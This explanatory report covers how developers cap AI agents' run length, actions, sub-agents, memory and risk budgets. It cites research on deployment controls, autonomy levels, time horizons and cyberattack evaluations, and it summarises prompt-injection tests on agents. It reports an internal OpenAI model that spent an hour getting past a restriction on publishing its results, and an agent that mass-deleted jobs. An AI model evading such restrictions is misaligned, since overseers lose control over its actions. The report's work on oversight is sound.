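# Limiting how long and how often an AI model may act, and relaxing the limits over deployment

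## What structured access means for a model that acts

Structured access means letting people use an artificial intelligence (AI) model through a controlled interface without giving them the model itself. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, customers send requests to it over the internet, and the developer sets the rules for what each customer may do. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude this way. Some models now search files, run programs and send messages on a user's behalf, as well as answering questions. The developer can use the interface to limit how long such a model works on a task, how many actions it takes in an hour and which actions it may combine in sequence. The developer can start with tight limits and relax them as evidence of safe behaviour builds up.

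*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term for an arm's-length interaction between user and AI system, which the developer builds by technical and often bureaucratic means. This should prevent harmful use of the system, whether or not the user intends the harm, and stop the user from escaping the restrictions by altering the system or making another one like it. Rules about who may use the system, and for what, are called "use controls". Protections against tampering and copying are called "modification and reproduction controls".

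Use controls do not last long without protection against tampering. Anyone who has a model's weights, the file of numbers that make up the trained model, can train it a little further (fine-tuning) and can remove the developer's safeguards that way. Shevlane attributes this difficulty to software being both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. An online interface lets people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. Publishing only part of the information is a poor substitute. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive replies, so they released it without the final piece of code it needs to generate text. Users either could not run the model or found replacement code online and had a complete working version.

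A developer can place a use control in the AI system itself or in the procedure by which people reach it. Shevlane's example is a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses. The developer could use a software-level control, such as removing medical text from the training data, or leave the model unchanged and use a procedural control, such as turning away customers who want it for diagnosis. Other procedural controls include tiers, which give different kinds of customer different access, and quotas on how many times each customer may query the model. A ceiling on how long a model may act is a procedural control similar to a quota. Software enforces the ceiling, but the ceiling changes nothing inside the model, so the developer can raise or lower it without retraining.

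Hosting in the cloud makes such a ceiling enforceable, because every request passes through machines that the developer controls. The developer can monitor traffic, refuse the next request and block an account that breaks the rules, and OpenAI's early conditions for using its GPT-3 language model depended on this. The developer can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them or stop recipients from passing them on. Shevlane discusses protections for models that run on the user's own hardware, such as licence keys that expire and weights that work well only with a secret key. These are generally less secure, and the developer cannot directly see what the user is doing. Control over hosting also concentrates power in the developer's hands, an objection that Shevlane discusses.

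### From limiting the user to limiting the model

GPT-3 produced text, and a person or a fixed program decided what to do with it. The rules that Shevlane described suited that arrangement. They covered who could query the model, for what purpose and how often. Even the query quotas applied to each user, partly to stop them from collecting enough outputs to train an imitation of the model.

Suppose an employee at a company gives a language model one instruction: sort this morning's 40 support emails into billing, technical faults and complaints, and answer the simple billing questions. The model can only produce text, so the company runs it inside a *harness*, the software that passes information to the model, carries out the actions it requests and can stop it. The model first requests the list of unread messages. A request to outside software is a *tool call*. When the harness returns the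 list, the model has completed one *step*, which consists of choosing an action and receiving its result. The model then opens and labels each email, using a separate step for each action. Listing the messages takes one step, and opening and labelling them takes 80. If 12 emails need answers, and each answer takes one step, the model has taken 93 steps when it reports that it has finished.

A *run* is everything between the instruction and that report, and its *trajectory* is the whole sequence of actions, judged together. An *agent* is a model that pursues a task in this way, acting in a loop and receiving the result of each action before choosing the next. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow by its repeated cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome.

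The employee made one request, and the agent took 93 actions that the employee did not pick. A quota on the employee's requests would count this as one use, while a quota on calls to the model would count more than 90, since each step needs a new call. Vetting the employee would not help much either. Suppose the agent misreads the company's refund policy and promises money to all 12 billing customers. The employee meant no harm, and the company had allowed the agent to send replies. The damage depends on how many replies the agent sends before anyone notices, and a limit on the agent's own activity can reduce that number.

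Each of those replies involves three decisions, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes. The model proposes the action, the harness applies its policy, and the outside service, here the mail server, finally authorises it. The action can still be wrong, because a technically valid tool call can break the company's rules. The separation matters for structured access because the model's developer often does not run the harness. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, leave permission for individual tools to the customer's application, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

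The limits can even come from the user. In *RATION* (2026), a scheme for controlling agents' access according to risk, a language model reads the user's request and extracts the constraints in it. These can be the permitted values of an argument, the largest amount in one call, or a total across calls. An employee who told the email agent to refund at most £20 per customer and £100 altogether would have set both a per-action limit and a total. The scheme treats the request as trusted and applies the limits to the agent. It also instructs the extracting model not to add restrictions that the request does not state, so if an employee mentions no numbers, this step sets no numerical limit.

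The idea of limiting an AI system's activity is older than structured access. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed an "Oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that even this would be considerably difficult to control. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that advanced AI could consist of many services performing bounded tasks, with no need for one open-ended agent. Drexler expected competition to impose some of the limits, because a service has to deliver results with limited time and resources, and pressure to cut costs reduces activity that does not serve the task. This argument applies better to systems that stray from their task than to systems that make mistakes while doing it, such as an email agent that promises the wrong refunds. Drexler also thought that people should decide how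 strictly to apply control measures based on experience of which systems prove reliable and which fail.

### Limits as settings that a developer can change

A developer who finds something worrying when testing a model before release can restrict its deployment instead of releasing it freely or shelving it. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed testing models both for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for a tendency to use them harmfully. An appendix lists nine deployment variables that the developer could change in response to bad results. The "autonomy" variable covers whether the system carries out tasks or only responds to queries, how long its chains of actions can be, and whether the model can define new types of action. The email agent would gain this last ability if the company let it write and run its own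 scripts. The "scale" variable covers the number of end users, the number of agents running at one time, and how many times a day users or programs call the model. Other variables include which tools the model can use, how closely the developer monitors it, and whether it has access to many users' interactions at once, which could let it plan across them.

The paper presents safe deployment as a gradual process, with a diagram in which a model's exposure to the outside world grows as evidence about its safety accumulates. The evidence comes from evaluations, by the developer and by outsiders, and from early small-scale deployment. The diagram is qualitative and doesn't specify how much evidence justifies a given level of exposure. Exposure can also shrink, since Shevlane and colleagues recommend continuous review, in which the developer may adjust or end a deployment at any time. Their reasons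 are that users find applications that nobody tested and that developers change models after release, for instance by connecting them to more tools. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model with badly misdirected behaviour could pose extreme risk even in a small and restrictive deployment.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) turned the list into a set of responses for use after something has gone wrong. It borrows from incident response in cybersecurity, where a team prepares its tools and triggers in advance, monitors for trouble, acts, and then restores service. The responses range from blocking individual users to removing a model from the market, and a developer can combine them or limit them to particular customers. Some could trigger automatically, where a failure might spread faster than people can react, while others would need a human decision. The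 table pairs some of these responses with the variables they adjust. The pairings are approximate, and the settings for the email agent are invented.

| Variable in Shevlane and colleagues | Response in O'Brien and colleagues | Possible setting for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per day | Cap the tool calls or prompts in a given time | 60 tool calls an hour |
| Length of action chains | Reset the session after a set number of prompts or outputs | A fresh session after 100 steps |
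| New types of action | Stop the model from assigning itself new sub-goals | No scripts of its own |
| Tool use | Cut off web browsing or other outside services | Read and label, but not send |
| Planning across users | Confine each copy of the model to fewer interactions | One customer's messages at a time |

The row on action chains fits least closely. O'Brien and colleagues propose session resets mainly to reduce what a model can "remember" from earlier in its work. Their entry on autonomy limits covers new actions and task execution but sets no explicit limit on the length of a chain. A reset interrupts a long run only if the harness does not pass the unfinished task to the next session.

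In one of their invented cases, a limit on users turns out to have limited agents too. After a long period of safe commercial use, a company responds to customer feedback by sharply raising the number of prompts its model accepts per hour. Some customers had been building agents on the model, but the old limit forced the agents to stop several minutes into each hour. The higher limit makes them practical, and start-ups sell them widely. Journalists then discover that people have used such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and it emerges that a network of agents has been stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company brings back the hourly limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit again some months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other restrictions and tracking.

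The case is fictional, so it gives no evidence of how often this happens, but it exposes a weakness in the company's reasoning for relaxing its limit. The long safe record came from a period when agents could barely run, so it was little evidence of how they would behave once the limit was relaxed. The company could still reverse its decision because it hosted the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their proposal because a developer has almost no way to impose such restrictions on them.

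### Capability and autonomy

Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in how much they do without asking, because a developer can require an agent to ask before doing things the model is capable of doing alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats this as the developer's choice. So a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

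*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, describes five levels, named after the user's role. At level 1 the user is an *operator*. The employee sorts the inbox and asks the email agent for a suggested label or a summary of a long complaint. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent might take the billing questions while the employee handles complaints, and the employee can edit the plan or take over the agent's share. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does the work itself but consults the employee on matters such as tone. The employee can pause it and ask for changes but may not be able to take control directly. At level 4 the user is an *approver*. The agent contacts the employee only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, or needs approval for a consequential action such as a refund. At level 5 the user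 is an *observer*, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control.

The model, the tools and the inbox can be identical at all five levels. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which is an agent's capacity to carry out intended actions and depends partly on its tools. An agent that can only operate a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it works through thousands of sums with nobody watching. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the two as separate design axes, each with five levels, and argues that organisations often deliberately choose low autonomy for high-stakes work because they want checkpoints and a person who answers for the decision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five user roles to sort a company's agents by risk, traces such graded scales to a ten-level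 scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The levels of automation used for cars belong to the same tradition.

Other schemes tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the levels of autonomy Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 correlate with their levels of generality. Feng and colleagues reply that strong capabilities are useful at every level of autonomy, and that a weak agent can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. They conclude that a capability benchmark, which records how many tasks an agent completes, cannot measure its autonomy.

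Their alternative is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, a user gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it reaches the threshold. The help it needed determines its level. This procedure fits poorly with their own definition, because it measures how much help an agent needs, which depends largely on its capability, while the developer may have good reason to require more user involvement than that. For example, an email agent that answers billing questions well alone could still have to ask before it promises a refund.

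A level can also mislead about risk. Some companies' safety policies set thresholds by whether an agent can, without help, complete a task such as earning its own revenue. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that an agent which fails alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve" may be about as risky as one that needs no approval. Approval protects little if the user has stopped reading the requests, and the essay leaves open how to prevent this. It proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover only a given model, set of tools and environment, so adding a tool would require a renewal.

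Even a dependable level does not limit how much an agent does. A level 4 email agent that asks for approval only before refunds could label 40 messages between two approvals, or 40,000. If it has misunderstood what counts as a complaint, the number of customers affected depends on separate limits.

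## Choosing what to limit

A developer choosing a limit can start from a particular harm, work out what the agent would need to cause it, and restrict that. Different harms call for different limits, even for the email agent. A ceiling on messages reduces how many wrong refunds the agent can promise. But the agent could forward a customer's bank details to a stranger in a single message, so to prevent that the developer should restrict which addresses it can write to. Overloading the company's order system may require many copies of the agent running at once, and building up a profile of a customer over several months requires a memory that lasts from run to run.

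O'Brien and colleagues match restrictions to threats. They suggest filtering a model's outputs to stop dangerous biological or chemical designs from spreading, and limiting how often it produces outputs to slow misinformation. A frequency limit suits misinformation because a campaign depends on volume, whereas one leaked design can be enough to do serious damage.

*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026), a talk drawing on work with Anthropic's software-testing systems, describes an accident with a cleanup agent. The agent listed computing jobs it judged useless and prepared to delete them, but part of its command came out empty, so the command matched every job. It deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting roughly 20 engineers. Some of the jobs were long training runs that may not have had saved checkpoints.

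The agent used Malhotra's credentials, so it did only what Malhotra had permission to do. To cause this harm, it had to be able to delete other people's jobs, and to delete many of them before anyone reacted. A limit on steps would probably have done little, because one faulty selection covered all the jobs. Removing the agent's ability to delete would have prevented the accident, but a person would have had to make every legitimate deletion. A neighbouring team chose to cap deletions per hour, separately for each kind of resource and each namespace (a partition of the shared computing cluster). Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of jobs.

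### Comparing the units

The table compares six units a developer could use to set a limit. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Unit | What a ceiling bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | How many times the model chooses what to do next | One step can hold several tool calls, or a script that performs a thousand operations |
| Tool calls | Requests to outside software | One call can affect one record or every record |
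| Tokens | How much text the model reads and writes | Harmful actions that need few words, and work that a script does outside the model |
| Clock time | How long a run can continue | The amount of work per minute, which grows as models get faster |
| Money | Spending on the model | Harmful actions that cost little to perform |
| Parallel runs | How many runs are active at one moment | What each run does, and how many runs follow one another |

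Some steps can involve much more activity than others. Anthropic's *agent loop*, a guide to the company's software kit for building agents, describes an agent that repairs failing tests in four steps. It first runs the tests, then reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and finally reports the result. The four steps contain five tool calls. A limit of two steps would have stopped the agent before it edited a file.

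Scripts let an agent take even more actions per step. In an example from Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, Claude checks 20 employees' expenses with one script that makes all 20 lookups. Without the script, it would need 20 rounds of calling a tool and reading the result. Token counts also leave out much of this work, because the intermediate results never reach the model. According to Anthropic, ten direct calls use roughly ten times the tokens of ten scripted calls that return a summary, so a token limit could allow about ten times as many calls once the agent uses scripts.

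Anthropic counts each scripted call separately towards its rate limits, and a developer who wants to limit an agent's actions should do the same. Even this count could understate the scale of the cleanup accident, since one delete command can cover 200 jobs. A limit on deletions should therefore count deleted jobs.

Clock time is easy to measure, but a fast agent can do a lot of damage before it runs out. The default timeout in GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, part of a guide to running agents on code repositories, is 20 minutes. At the speed of the cleanup accident, an agent would delete more than 2,600 jobs in that time. A spending cap becomes looser when prices fall, because the same sum buys more work. But it can cover an agent together with any *sub-agents*, the agents it starts to do parts of its task. Anthropic's kit counts their spending toward the cap, but the total can go slightly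 over because the kit can add the cost of a response only after the response arrives, and sub-agents may spend a little more before they stop.

A developer can combine several units. *RATION* counts tokens, all tool calls, and, separately, the calls that change data or contact a third party. It sets each threshold at a level that 95% of past harmless runs of similar tasks stayed within. When a call would cross a threshold, the harness holds it, asks the model to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. After three interventions the threshold is more than three times its original value, so this method triggers repeated checks but doesn't set a firm ceiling. Whichever unit the developer picks, the harness has to count it, because most models in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) systematically exceeded the tool-call budget stated in their prompt.

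### Limits on what an agent can combine

An agent allowed to read customer records and email strangers can leak the records, even if each permission is reasonable alone. A developer can prevent this by restricting which tools are available in the same run.

The tests of *RATION* indicate how much a list of permitted tools adds to other limits. Attackers planted instructions in material that the agent read, and an attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, 53.7% of attacks succeeded without any defence. Limits taken from the user's request, such as permitted recipients and total amounts, reduced this to 9.1%. Restricting the agent to tools that similar tasks had used reduced it further to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds on calls and tokens reduced it to 1.4%.

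With the thresholds, the agent completed 57.3% of its AgentDyn tasks under attack, down from 63.6% without them. On telecommunications tasks from another benchmark, DTap, attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time with or without the thresholds. *RATION* added the thresholds last, so they could stop only the attacks that had got past the other controls.

A tool list can also be too narrow to be useful. Across all of DTap, a defence called Tool Filter restricted the available tools so heavily that task completion under attack fell from 65.7% to 27.3%. Developers also need to check what a setting does. In Anthropic's kit, the list of "allowed" tools approves those tools in advance, but unlisted tools stay available unless the developer blocks them on a separate list.

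#### Reading and writing

Many designs let an agent read freely but limit what it can change. In GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent has no permission to write to the code repository. It requests changes, and a separate job with its own permissions carries them out, up to a limit for each kind of change. By default, one run can open one issue (a report of a bug or task), post one comment, merge one pull request (a proposed change to the code) and close ten pull requests. The developer can raise a limit for a workflow that needs more.

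Malhotra also separates writes by whether anyone would notice a mistake. If an agent wrongly switches a software test back on, the test fails visibly and an engineer can switch it off again. If the agent wrongly switches a test off, every check can still pass while a bug reaches users. The agent may therefore switch tests on, but only the engineer on duty may switch them off. Similarly, the developer of the email agent could let it reopen complaints freely but require approval before it closes them, because an employee will soon see a complaint it wrongly reopened but may never look at one it wrongly closed.

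#### Sub-agents and later runs

If an agent can start other agents, a limit on each run may not limit the total, because each new agent gets its own allowance of steps. If every agent starts three more, the third generation of new agents has 27 members and the fifth has 243. GitHub uses a similar example to explain why, by default, a run can assign only one task to another agent, which produces a single chain of agents instead of a branching tree. GitHub's default limit for starting other workflows, which are automated sequences of jobs, is three, so branching is still possible if those workflows can start more.

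OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, describes two default limits. At most six agent threads can be open at once, and the main agent's sub-agents cannot start others. OpenAI warns that allowing deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of new agents. Only six threads could still be open at once, but new agents could replace those that had finished, so the total could keep growing.

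An agent can also act more often by scheduling its own later runs. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes how the Claude model can set a task to repeat as often as once a minute. Repeating tasks expire after seven days so that a forgotten one doesn't run indefinitely, and a session can hold up to 50 scheduled tasks. A task that repeats every five minutes could still run about 2,000 times before it expires. Developers can switch the scheduler off.

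Whether a limit carries over to the next run depends on the unit. In Anthropic's kit, if the agent reaches its step limit while another message is waiting, the step count restarts for that message but the spending total carries over. GitHub prevents some later runs from starting. An issue or comment that an agent's workflow posts under the built-in automation account does not trigger further workflows, which prevents two workflows from triggering each other in an endless loop.

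#### New kinds of action

An agent can get more done in each step by writing its own tools. *AllocBench* (2026), a test of how well agents decide when to build a tool, notes that building one takes a fixed amount of work but makes later uses take much less work. Suppose the email agent spends 20 steps writing a script that answers a standard billing question, and then needs one step to run it on 500 messages. If its limit is 100 steps, it could send 40,000 replies in the remaining 80.

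*AllocBench* found that leading models could allocate a budget in abstract exercises but failed to do so when deciding whether to build tools. A newer model that makes this decision better could do much more within the same step limit. To limit this, the developer can forbid the agent to save scripts, or count every message a script sends as one sent by the agent.

#### Memory

Memory lets an agent spread a task over runs that each stay within their limits. An agent that records one detail about a customer every day can build up a profile without a long run. O'Brien and colleagues suggest resetting sessions and reducing the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Resuming an old session has the opposite effect. In Anthropic's kit, the model regains the files it read, its analysis and the record of its past actions.

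Losing memory can also make an agent less safe. When a conversation approaches the size of the context window, Anthropic's kit replaces older messages with a summary. The summary may omit an instruction from the start of the run, such as a rule never to refund more than £20. Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the kit includes with every request. For a rule about refunds, a check in the payment service would be safer because it would not depend on the model's memory.

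### Weighting actions by severity

A plain count of actions gives a draft the same weight as a refund. A severity-weighted budget deducts points for each action according to how hard it is to undo, and blocks any action that needs more points than remain. Suppose the email agent has 100 points for each run. Reading an email uses 0 points, drafting a reply uses 1, sending it uses 5 and refunding a customer uses 25, so drafting and sending a reply uses 6. The table shows the most replies the agent can draft and send for each number of refunds.

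| Refunds | Replies drafted and sent | Points used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 | 97 |
| 2 | 8 | 98 |
| 3 | 4 | 99 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 |

If labelling, like reading, uses no points, the agent's morning of 40 emails and 12 answers uses 72 points, which leaves enough for one refund. The agent could instead use the whole budget on 100 drafts, which would do no harm until someone sent them, or on four refunds without telling the customers. Because reading uses no points, the budget does not limit it, even when the emails contain private information.

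The budget would not have prevented the agent's 12 mistaken promises of refunds, because they count as ordinary replies and use 72 points in total. The company may have to honour every one. The weights are also hard to justify. A refund uses five times as many points as a message, even though a company may be able to recover a mistaken refund but cannot recall a message that has revealed a customer's bank details. A refund of £5 uses as many points as one of £5,000. Small changes to the weights can also matter. If a refund used 26 points, the budget would cover only three refunds.

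In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) proposed a more principled approach, which deducts from a budget the loss that would remain after every available attempt at recovery. Because nobody knows this loss in advance, the deduction is an estimate high enough to cover it in 95% of cases. Mohammadi tested the idea on a simulated fleet of 50 purchasing agents, each of which could place orders of up to $50,000. The budget was $250,000, the most their company would accept losing in a trading day. The company could recover 75% of an order's value on average, but the cautious estimate put the loss at 52% of the value. A $50,000 order therefore used $26,000 of the budget, which allowed nine such orders.

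The simulation then gave all the agents a reason to buy at once, such as a sudden rise in a supplier's price. With only individual caps and rate limits, the fleet's losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 simulated runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, the losses reached 48 times the limit. A shared budget kept losses within the limit in every run. When some orders were refundable and others final, it also allowed 1.8 times as much business by value as a cap that counted every order in full.

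These results depend on correct prices. When Mohammadi halved the charges, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. Charging four times too much was safe, but the agents could then carry out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, measured by value. Developers would notice overcharging quickly because the agents would keep running out of budget, so Mohammadi recommends setting prices too high when in doubt. Prices that are correct on average can also fail. When the event that made everyone buy also reduced the recoverable share from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs.

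Mohammadi suggests separate budgets when lost money, exposed data and interrupted services can't be measured on a common scale. The email agent could have one budget for refunds and another for messages that contain personal information, so nobody would have to decide how many pounds a leaked address is worth.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) uses a similar budget and compares each action with a fixed safe alternative. The harness allows an action only if its cautious charge, *c*, is no more than the remaining budget, *B*, and then subtracts *c* from *B*. Otherwise it substitutes something safer or asks a person. The total charged for permitted actions can never exceed the starting budget. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves this, but warns that charging for actions need not improve an agent's behaviour. The charges can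 push the agent towards worse outcomes elsewhere, and an agent with no safer way to do its task may simply refuse it.

For the most serious actions, a developer can avoid using points. Malhotra requires someone else to approve an action if the agent couldn't undo it by itself or if a mistake would do unacceptable damage. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, likewise sets permissions separately for each kind of action. In Zeltser's example, an agent that removes fraudulent emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently remove a legitimate message.

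A simple allowance can limit less serious changes. Malhotra gives each caller (a person or agent making requests) an allowance of disruptive actions that refills over time. The allowance can be larger in the caller's own namespace than in a shared one, where a mistake would affect other people. This is a crude form of weighting, but the developer chooses only a few numbers and can explain each one. The email agent could have an allowance for sent messages and need approval for every refund.

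### Limits for safety and limits for capacity

Many limits on agents exist to control costs or protect servers. *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends spending limits for each cycle of an agent's loop, each task and each day. It also recommends capping tool calls, which cost money, and memory, because the customer pays for everything in the context window each time the model runs. As an agent approaches its daily budget, AWS prefers to slow it down before stopping it. This suits a cost limit because the agent keeps working at a lower cost. But slowing an agent that is sending wrong refund promises helps only if someone uses the extra time to notice and stop it.

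The same control can serve both purposes. GitHub lets a developer cap how many runs a user can start in a period, for instance five an hour, and presents the cap as one of several protections against runaway workflows. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, describes it as a way to stop a flood of incoming issues from using up the computing budget. By default, the cap exempts anyone with write access to the repository. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep strangers from using up the budget, but less sense if the aim is to protect against an agent's mistakes, because the agent can misread an instruction no matter who starts the run.

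One way to separate the purposes is to ask whether a limit would still be needed if computing power were unlimited. Anthropic shifts the start of scheduled tasks by up to 30 minutes so that they don't all reach its servers together, a rule it could then drop. GitHub's advice that developers match an agent's output to the time people have to review it would still apply, because more servers would not give reviewers more time.

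The distinction matters most when someone wants to raise a limit. In the fictional case by O'Brien and colleagues, the company raised a prompt limit that had also been restraining agents. Recording each limit's purpose would make this mistake less likely. Zeltser's matrix lists the harm that remains possible in each workflow, the safeguard against it, and the events that should reopen the decision. For the email agent, the company could record that the ceiling on replies protects customers from wrong promises, so that an engineer does not raise it just because the servers have spare capacity.

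## Setting a limit on the length of a run

A *run-length limit* is a cap on the steps, tokens or time a single run may use. A longer run lets an agent finish harder tasks, but also gives it more time to make mistakes or complete something harmful. To choose the limit, a developer has to estimate how quickly the benefits and risks each grow with the length of the run.

### Length and success

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task, then the agent completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. The email agent's 93-step morning would go perfectly on 39% of days if it got 99% of its steps right, and on 91% of days if it got 99.9% right. The chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps at 99%, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. So an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can take on tasks about ten times as long with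 the same chance of success.

The assumption that one wrong step ruins the task is often too strict. An agent that mislabels one email can still label the rest correctly, and a coding agent that reruns its tests can find and repair a bad edit. For such tasks, p should be the chance that the agent completes a step without making a mistake it won't recover from.

Steps vary in size, so researchers often measure a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), from the research organisation METR, proposed the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) noticed that METR's results roughly fit a constant rate of failure per minute of human work. The time horizon is then a half-life, and an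 agent with time horizon h completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). Doubling the length of the task squares the probability, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

In November 2026, METR put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The table applies Ord's formula to that figure.

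| Success rate required | Length as a share of the time horizon | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.014 | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 2 minutes |

Results for an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, give a rough check on the second row. Its time horizon was 59 minutes, which implies 19 minutes at 80% success, and METR measured 15. The bottom rows are much less certain. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% time horizon of zero.

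#### Human time is not running time

The 27 hours describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a 27-hour task in 5.4 hours, so a 27-hour limit on its running time would allow five times as much work as the task requires. METR doesn't publish running times because they vary greatly with the computing provider and the agent's set-up. A developer therefore has to measure its own agent's speed before turning a time horizon into a limit.

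A large amount of work is not the same as a long task. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Sorting 4,000 emails is similar, since the agent can label each message without remembering the others. A typical long task in METR's sense is repairing a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

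The time horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. Work inside a company is less tidy. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which covers the company's own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). If those tasks take three hours on average, Ord's formula gives a time horizon of about 2.7 hours, a tenth of METR's figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence at 80% success. Time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

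Even on METR's own tasks, it is uncertain how long people take. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between people could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour time horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Two other findings limit how far a developer can rely on the half-life formula. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A developer therefore can't infer much about five-hour tasks from good results on half-hour ones. METR also reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another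 third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with an overall success rate of 50% may thus never complete many of the tasks, however long it runs.

### Harmful work that needs a long run

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how a model's success at attacking computer systems depends on the length of its run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Ten models attempted 71 short hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens per run, and five attempted a simulated attack on a company-style network with up to 100 million. The network attack had 32 steps, and a model's score was the share it completed. Each model made five attempts at every task.

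Larger budgets substantially improved performance in cybersecurity, and newer models usually scored higher at the large budgets. One version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. A model that fails within a small budget may have run out of tokens, so a low score in a short test does not show that longer runs are safe. The results also suggest that a token limit can restrict what a capable model achieves, provided that the developer tests the model at that limit and repeats the test for each new model.

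An attacker might try to replace one long run with many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches, with the same total budget, on mathematics, medicine, software and general knowledge. Separate attempts helped most on questions that needed no continuing environment and least on tasks such as software engineering, where the agent's earlier work changed what it could do next. Each stage of a network attack also builds on the last, so a limit on run length should hinder network attacks more than question-answering. But the separate attempts in this comparison all started from scratch. A real attacker could save the results of one run for the next, and access gained in one run does not disappear when the run ends.

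A limit also has to be short enough to stop an attack before it is complete. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested attack agents on 1,148 simulated network scenarios, with at most 300 turns and one hour per run. The best model, Kimi-K3, completed 55.7% of the attacks when it received the most information about the task, 20.1% with less information, and 15.4% with the least. An hour was therefore enough for more than half of these attacks when the agent knew what to look for, and an attacker might use an earlier run to find that out.

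Larger networks required more work. From the smallest to the largest version of the same scenario, every model's success rate fell by about ten percentage points, while the median number of tool calls rose by 51–74% and the running time by 71–84%. So the same limit will restrict an attack on a large organisation more than an attack on a small one.

Some of the danger comes from a model's persistence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that spent an hour finding a way past a restriction on publishing its results. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. OpenAI later paused access to the internal model. A half-hour limit would have interrupted this attempt, though a second run with the first run's notes might have finished it.

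### When shorter runs reduce harm

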